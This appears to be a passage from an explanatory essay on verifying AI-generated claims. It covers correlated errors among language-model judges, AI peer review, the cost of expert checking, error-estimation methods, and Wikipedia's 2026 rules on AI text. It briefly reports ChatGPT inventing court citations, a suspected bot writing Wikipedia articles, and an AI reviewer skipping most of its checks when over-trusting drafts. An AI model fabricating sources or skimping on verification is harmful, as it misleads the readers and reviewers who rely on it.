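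That is too unreliable to correct articles automatically, but it can help editors decide where to look. Eight experienced editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE than with search engines and other tools. The researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several contradictions, so the gain might be smaller on ordinary pages. The browser extension the editors used did not seem to be publicly available when Bayer reviewed the research for the Signpost in *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia*.

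A system like CLAIRE might have flagged the Bicholim article by comparing it with Shivaji's biography. But an editor could have removed the contradiction by changing the date of the war, as one reader proposed.

A made-up claim passes this check if it contradicts nothing else. No other article contradicted the one on Jar'Edo Wens, because nobody had written about him before the hoax. Zhemao's articles were mostly consistent with one another because she had written them all, and a program that counted matching statements as support would have rated them as more reliable. On niche topics, a true claim may also appear in only one place, so the absence of a contradiction is weak evidence that a claim is true.

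### Why several AI judges can share one mistake

Language models can also check a claim against what they learned in training. The hoax classifier of 2016 used only features such as links and account histories, whereas a language model may have learned that Portugal did not hold Bicholim in 1640. This knowledge is least reliable for obscure subjects. In *PhantomBench*, models responded to nonexistent concepts much as they did to rare real ones, so a model's failure to recognise a poet is weak evidence that the poet is invented.

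Developers often try to make such judgements more reliable by asking several models. This works well if the models make different mistakes. Suppose three models each wrongly accept 100 out of 1,000 false claims. If their mistakes are independent, all three will accept only about one of the 1,000.

Now suppose that all three judges learned the same 80 false claims from the same web pages, and that each accepts another 20 at random. Each judge still accepts 100 false claims, but all three now accept about 80 of the same ones. Adding the second and third judges removes only about 20 of the first judge's 100 mistakes, and adding a hundred more judges like these would not remove the other 80.

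Models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked a wrong answer at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but accurate models shared many errors even when they came from different companies. One explanation is that better models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are on the same misleading questions.

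The overlap may be larger in specialised fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), which covers code in the programming language Rust, reports that 55% of the modules that models made up appeared in more than one model's output. A programmer who asked a second model about such a module might get a false confirmation.

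Researchers can express this overlap as the number of independent judges that a panel is worth. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI choose the better of two responses. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth 3 ÷ 2.12, or 1.4 judges. Each was right about 92% of the time. With independent errors, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it reached only 93.3%.

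*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The table compares panels from three studies.

| Panel | Judges | Accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of majority vote | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better response (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 92% (average) | 93.3% | 1.4 |
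| Sentence pairs (Kohli) | 9 | 71.8% (best) | 72.0% | 2.2 |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | 90.5% (best) | 84.3% | – |

When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same ability would almost never all have agreed on a wrong answer. Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the sample deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But voting did not help on questions of fact with a single right answer either, such as those about Colombian law.

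Choosing models from different companies may do little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, read open models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one method of reading them, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as how different the two were.

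Gorbett and colleagues also tested a way to find some shared errors without ground truth. They asked models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the method exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so there was no contradiction to find.

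Voting works better when the models' mistakes differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement between models can select correct answers better than programs trained to grade each step of a model's reasoning, though by its analysis this depends on how independent the models' errors are. Neither voting nor debate can supply a fact that none of the models learned.

### Searching for errors in research papers

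Shared errors matter less when models search for problems and a person checks what they find. The person can then review a mistake that only one model detects, whereas in a majority vote two models that miss the mistake could outvote the one that detects it.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through general AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together they found 93. The best model cost about 30 cents a paper. The BMJ's reviewers had found at most a third of the major planted errors on average, though those were different errors in a different field.

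The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many measures and published only the ones that worked. The removal left no wrong sentence to find, and no system flagged that the statement was missing.

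Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments, and it is unclear how many of the comments unrelated to the planted errors were correct. A journal that used several systems might catch more errors, but it would also get the false alarms from each one and need more time to check the comments.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, in 2,500 published AI papers. One model looked for errors and a second tried to remove false alarms. The system flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper.

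The researchers reviewed 316 of these flags by hand and confirmed 263, or 83%. They judged that 86 of the confirmed mistakes might change a result or mislead a reader. The researchers were assessing their own system, and the papers' authors, who might have explained some of the apparent mistakes, did not review the flags. But mistakes in formulas and sums are relatively easy to confirm, so the true share is unlikely to be very different from 83%.

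The system also missed 40% of the 90 mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues had planted in their own papers, so a clean report from such a system is only moderate evidence that a paper has no mistakes.

Most of these errors were visible in the paper itself. But in one case, the system noticed that a paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs of items when it was about 0.3 million. The system had no search engine, so it must have learned the correct size in training. It is less likely to catch such an error about a dataset that only one laboratory has used.

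### Evidence that nobody has put online

A program can check a claim only against evidence it has. If the only letter that dates a treaty is in a box of unscanned papers in Lisbon, an AI system may be able to work out which box to request, but a person has to open it. Scanning the letter would let a machine check the date next time. Someone would still have to decide that it was worth scanning and perhaps establish that it was genuine.

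Other claims depend on objects and places. A photograph of the hill above Trabzon might have cast doubt on the fortress of Amberlihisar, but checking for a buried ruin would require an excavation. The specimen of an obscure fossil may be in a museum drawer under the wrong label.

Sometimes the evidence exists only in people's memories. An AI system could have written the email that exposed the Jacob Isaacson hoax, but it would still have needed Matt Eaton to reply truthfully.

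Some scientific claims have no evidence yet. If a chatbot predicts that an untested compound will kill a particular parasite, reviewers can look for faults in its reasoning and compare the prediction with results for similar compounds. Other models may agree with the prediction because they learned from the same papers. Somebody has to test the compound on the parasite to find out whether it works.

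## How should scarce expert time be spent?

Experts have to do the checks that machines can't, and AI is producing work faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents this at a software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer, and the company met it in ten months.

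### Output and review

The company's developers eventually wrote 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment as before. AI reviewers made up for much of the decline, with their coverage rising from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

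Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were not unusually likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers undo or fix a change only after somebody notices a problem, so these measures would miss a flaw like Heartbleed, which went unnoticed for two years. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit its developers' use of it, so output may grow less elsewhere.

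Scientists describe a similar shift. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% of respondents and shrunk for about 25%. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking AI output. These are the scientists' own estimates, and the survey recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

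ChatGPT usage records suggest that scientists check its answers selectively. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request called for more expertise. They may have checked other answers without telling ChatGPT.

AI has also made it harder for reviewers to decide which work deserves their time. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference's subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle. Reviewers used to take clear prose as a sign of clear thinking. Kostakos proposes that they should now mostly ignore the writing, because AI can make almost any paper read well.

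### What expert review costs

The price of an expert's opinion depends on the field and on how closely the expert has to look. For *LexPilot* (2026), a test of Chinese legal chatbots, two people with master's degrees in law earned $15 an hour. They only had to decide whether requests for legal advice contained enough information. Each reviewed 800 requests in 15 hours, a little over a minute per request, and together they cost 56 cents per request. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the cost of an oncologist's labelling at up to $500 an hour, with some tasks taking several hours.

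Review can use up most of the time that AI saves. OpenAI announced that leading models could complete the professional tasks in its GDPval test about 100 times faster than experts. But *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) cites figures showing that when an expert reviewed each result and redid the failures, GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast. Lijo calculates that review time would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times even if GPT-5 had made no mistakes.

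### How many claims should an expert check?

An expert can estimate a model's error rate by checking a random sample of its claims. If all n claims in the sample are correct, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in their own patients. The rule works because a long run of correct claims is unlikely unless errors are rare. If 1% of claims were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%.

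If each claim takes two hours to check, 300 claims take 600 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time work. That would cost $9,000 at the Chinese lawyers' rate and $300,000 at the oncologist's. If the expert found no errors in the 300 claims, the upper limit on the error rate would be 1%. A single error would raise that limit to about 1.6%. To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, the expert would need to check 3,000 claims and find no errors, which would take 6,000 hours.

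The rule also assumes that the expert notices every error. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review which found that software inspections catch 57% of defects on average. An expert who caught 57% of errors and found none in 300 claims could conclude only that the error rate was below about 1.8%.

Lijo gives a rule for when a person can reasonably stop checking a model's work. Let κ be the average time needed to find an error if there is one, R the time needed to repair it, and c the time it costs people later if it gets through. Checking is worthwhile if the share of drafts with an error is above

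κ ÷ (c − R).

In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to deal with later, which gives a threshold of 0.85%. Someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors before being 95% confident that the model's error rate was below that threshold.

The threshold is much higher on niche topics, where errors take longer to find. If finding one takes two hours and the other numbers stay the same, checking is worthwhile only if more than 20% of drafts have an error. A busy person could reasonably skip checking a model that is wrong one time in ten. But if an error makes ten readers lose ten hours each, the threshold falls to 2%, and that decision looks worse. Those readers don't contribute to the check, so the person deciding whether to do it may ignore their losses.

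Trusting a model too much usually does more harm than trusting it too little. In Lijo's example, if errors are common enough, someone who thinks they are ten times rarer than they are loses an average of 33.5 minutes per task, including later losses from missed errors, while someone who thinks they are ten times more common loses seven. Lijo also tested the effect of too much trust on an AI reviewer. When its instructions made the drafts seem ten times more reliable than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true error rate. People might respond less sharply, since the AI reviewer tended to check either everything or almost nothing.

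### Averages that hide niche topics

Suppose 90% of a model's claims are about familiar subjects and 1% of those are wrong, while the other 10% are about niche subjects and 20% of those are wrong. The overall error rate is 2.9%, and nobody could tell from that figure alone that the rate for niche subjects is 20%. Testing only familiar subjects would give an error rate of 1%.

A random sample of 300 claims would include only about 30 on niche topics. Auditors can get a better estimate with stratified sampling, which means dividing the claims into groups by topic, choosing a random sample from each group and reporting the groups separately.

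| | 300 claims at random | 150 from each group |
|---|---|---|
| Niche claims checked | 30 | 150 |
| Niche errors expected | 6 | 30 |
| 95% confidence interval for the niche error rate | 8% to 39% | 14% to 27% |
| Upper limit if no niche claim is wrong | 10% | 2% |

Auditors can still calculate the overall rate by weighting each group's rate by its true share of the claims. But the second sample takes longer to check. If a familiar claim takes ten minutes and a niche claim two hours, the first sample takes 105 hours and the second takes 325.

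Auditors also need a way to recognise niche claims beforehand. The number of independent sources, or of specialists able to judge the claim, would be a better guide than page views. Some claims will be impossible to check, and if auditors drop them, the hardest subjects disappear from the results. Reporting them as a third category, alongside right and wrong, avoids this.

An audit measures errors, but an expert may want to use the same hours to remove them. The value of removing an error depends on whether somebody else would have caught it anyway. Suppose other people would eventually catch 95% of the errors on familiar subjects and 2% of those on niche topics. An expert who checked 1,000 familiar claims would then remove ten errors, but other people would have caught nine or ten of them. Checking 1,000 niche claims would remove 200 errors, of which 196 would otherwise have remained.

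At ten minutes and two hours a claim, an hour spent on niche topics prevents about 33 times as many lasting errors as an hour spent on popular ones. The best use of that hour also depends on how much harm each error would do. If a lasting error about a common drug would hurt a hundred times as many people as one about a treaty, the expert should check the drug first.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

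Two reviewers who work separately can estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose one finds 20 errors in an article, the other finds 15, and 10 errors are on both lists. The first reviewer found 10 of the second reviewer's 15, or two thirds. If the first reviewer found two thirds of all the errors, there must be 30. Together the reviewers found 25, so about five remain. The mathematician George Pólya described this method in the 1970s, and Weisstein, in *Proofreading Mistakes*, gives the number that both readers missed as

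(a − c)(b − c) ÷ c,

where a and b are the numbers each reader found and c is the number they both found. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

The method assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find an error the first reviewer found than one the first reviewer missed. Suppose the article also contains 20 errors that can only be spotted by reading a Portuguese archive, and neither reviewer knows Portuguese. Their lists would not change, so they would still estimate that five errors remained when the true number was 25. On a niche topic, the few available reviewers may have learned from the same books or the same teacher, so they probably share many gaps in knowledge.

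Some errors are harder to find than others, which causes the same problem even when reviewers work independently. Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, notes that anyone can spot "hte", while fewer people would notice a misspelling in a German journal title. If a reader has a 90% chance of finding each error, four readings should leave one error in 10,000. In one of Tierney's examples, the average chance is still 90% but the errors vary in difficulty, and 22 in 10,000 remain.

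In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (1997), Briand, El Emam and colleagues tested such estimates on software requirements documents with known defects. The estimates were usually too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the methods that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others had a typical error of 5% to 16%. That is accurate enough to be useful, but many niche topics don't have four qualified reviewers.

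Two reviewers can still be enough for a rough decision about whether to inspect a document again. El Emam and Laitenberger simulated thousands of inspections and found that a version of the two-reviewer estimate led to better decisions than the usual practice of never reinspecting. A high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but a low one is weak evidence that few errors remain.

AI reviewers are easy to add but tend to notice the same things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of people. If two AI reviewers each found 20 errors and 19 were the same, the formula would put the number of remaining errors near zero, even if both had missed many of the same ones. A person and an AI overlapped only 5.1% of the time, so pairing them should catch a wider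 range of problems than pairing two AIs.

### Can planted errors measure reviewers?

Planting known errors makes it possible to estimate how many real errors a reviewer missed without using a second reviewer. If a reviewer finds 40 of 50 planted errors and 16 real ones, the reviewer seems to catch 80% of errors, which implies 20 real errors in all. The software engineer Harlan Mills proposed this method in 1972, but Briand and colleagues cite a later objection that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones.

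Recent experiments with AI support the objection. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on code that describes computer chips. They missed 9 of 504 planted bugs but 28 of 504 real ones, which other language models had introduced while writing the code. Planted bugs often changed a single symbol, whereas real ones were part of code that a model had generated to look right.

The gap was wider for a system that answers questions from a database and withholds answers it rates as doubtful. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports that the system's checks stopped 70% to 100% of planted errors, depending on the kind, but only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. The checks also withheld at least a third of the correct answers used for comparison. If the reviewers who found 16 real errors had caught only 43.7% of all the real errors,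 the true total would be about 37 instead of 20.

Planted errors are still a good way to compare two reviewers or to notice when one has stopped paying attention. They would be more realistic if researchers reused mistakes that an AI system had made and somebody had later caught. On a niche topic, a useful test would cite real books for claims they do not support, rather than invented titles that a catalogue search can expose. Even reused mistakes would somewhat overstate reviewers' ability to find errors, because somebody was already able to find each one.

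### Making producers do the checking

Reviewers need less time if submitters have to show that their text is sound. Wikipedia's editors have moved toward this in three steps.

In August 2025, the English Wikipedia let administrators delete obviously machine-generated, unchecked articles without the usual seven-day discussion. Supporters argued that editors had to be able to remove bogus text as quickly as others could generate it, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*. The rule saves time for everyone who would have joined the discussion, but it applies only when the signs of unchecked machine writing are clear.

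On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia banned editors from using a language model to write or rewrite article text. They may still use one to translate, or to suggest improvements to their own writing that add no new content. An earlier guideline had only barred them from using AI to generate new articles from scratch. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* describes how reports about AI had begun to overwhelm editors before the ban. More than 40 editors discussed the proposal, and support was overwhelming (Adair 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Earlier that month, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the ban, pointed out that such a program can work all day and night, which no human editor can do.

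The third step applies to translators working for OKA, the non-profit behind the disputed AI translations. A translator who receives four warnings within six months for text that fails verification will be blocked if it happens again. Editors may then delete that person's work without checking all of it, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it. 404 Media reported that OKA advertised $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected translators to publish 5 to 20 articles a week. A full-time translator would therefore have two to eight hours per article, which may not be enough to read the sources.

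OKA's president, Jonathan Zimmermann, said the organisation pays by the hour, sets no fixed quota and has added a check by a second AI model. He would have preferred the same rules for everyone, and he has a point, because a volunteer who makes the same mistakes does the same damage. But an organisation that pays for translations can also pay for someone to check them.

Whoever produces a claim can often check it with far less effort than a reviewer can. An author who took a fact from a Portuguese book can copy out the sentence in a minute, while a reviewer would first have to find the book. This advantage is greatest on niche topics, where the sources are hardest to get.

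Dishonest contributors such as Zhemao could invent their quotations, so reviewers would still need to check some at random. If they check one in ten, a contributor with ten invented quotations has about a 65% chance of being caught, provided the reviewers can get the books.

Paying people to find mistakes may also help. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a system that does this for written descriptions of videos. Writers lose a bonus if a reviewer corrects them, reviewers earn more for fixing poor work and lose money if their verdicts are wrong, and senior staff check reviewers at random. The largest cost was training the writers. Senior staff can settle a dispute about a description by checking the video, but on a niche topic they might know no more than the reviewers, and a penalty for disagreeing with them would then punish reviewers who were right.

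### The cost to true but obscure subjects

Stricter rules will remove some accurate articles along with the false ones. Suppose a blocked translator leaves behind 100 articles, 30 of which contain errors, and each article takes three hours to check. Deleting them all saves editors 300 hours but removes 70 accurate articles. Editors will probably rescue the accurate articles on well-known subjects, because somebody can readily vouch for them, but one on a minor French election may be lost because nobody available can check it.

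When a translated article is deleted, the loss is often temporary, because the original remains on another Wikipedia and somebody can translate it again. But an original article about an obscure poet may have no other version online. Administrators can restore deleted pages, but somebody has to know there was something worth restoring. Moving a doubtful article to a draft page does less damage than deleting it, because its author can keep working on it and readers are unlikely to mistake it for a finished article.

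A ban on AI text can also catch people who did not use AI. heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that the new rule includes a warning that some people write in a similar style to language models. Under the rule, editors should therefore consider whether the text follows Wikipedia's content policies, and look at the author's recent edits, before rejecting it. This sensibly protects newcomers, whose real articles editors have sometimes mistaken for hoaxes. But in doubtful cases somebody still has to open the sources, so the ban saves the most time where the problem was already obvious.

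The exception for translation puts more responsibility on the translator, who should know the foreign language well enough to confirm that the text is correct and should check the original's sources. Enforcing such a rule would have kept most articles out of the Greenlandic Wikipedia and left it nearly empty, though readers would probably have lost little.

### Journals, courts and AI companies

Some scientific conferences now encourage authors to look for mistakes before reviewers see their papers. In 2026, the organisers of STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, and ICML, a large machine-learning conference, gave authors access to an AI reviewing tool from Google. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that 35.4% of theory authors found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. This figure covers only people who took part in the trial, so it may not hold for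 all authors. Authors are well placed to use such a tool because they know their own proofs and can quickly dismiss a false alarm that might take a reviewer an afternoon to rule out.

American federal courts have long put this duty on lawyers. A lawyer who signs a court filing vouches that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its claims, which is why the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* could fine the passenger's lawyers for citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The threat of a fine takes little of the court's time until somebody finds a fabrication, but it depends on an opponent or a judge checking the filings.

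AI companies could accept a similar duty for their models' claims. OpenAI did not state how many questions were in its internal test of GPT-6 Astra for made-up claims, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error. A more useful report would give, for each kind of topic, the number of claims checked, the number that were wrong and the number that nobody could settle. An outside auditor would also have to draw the sample from the model's ordinary answers, because a company that chose the topics itself could keep to familiar ones and truthfully report an error rate of 1%.
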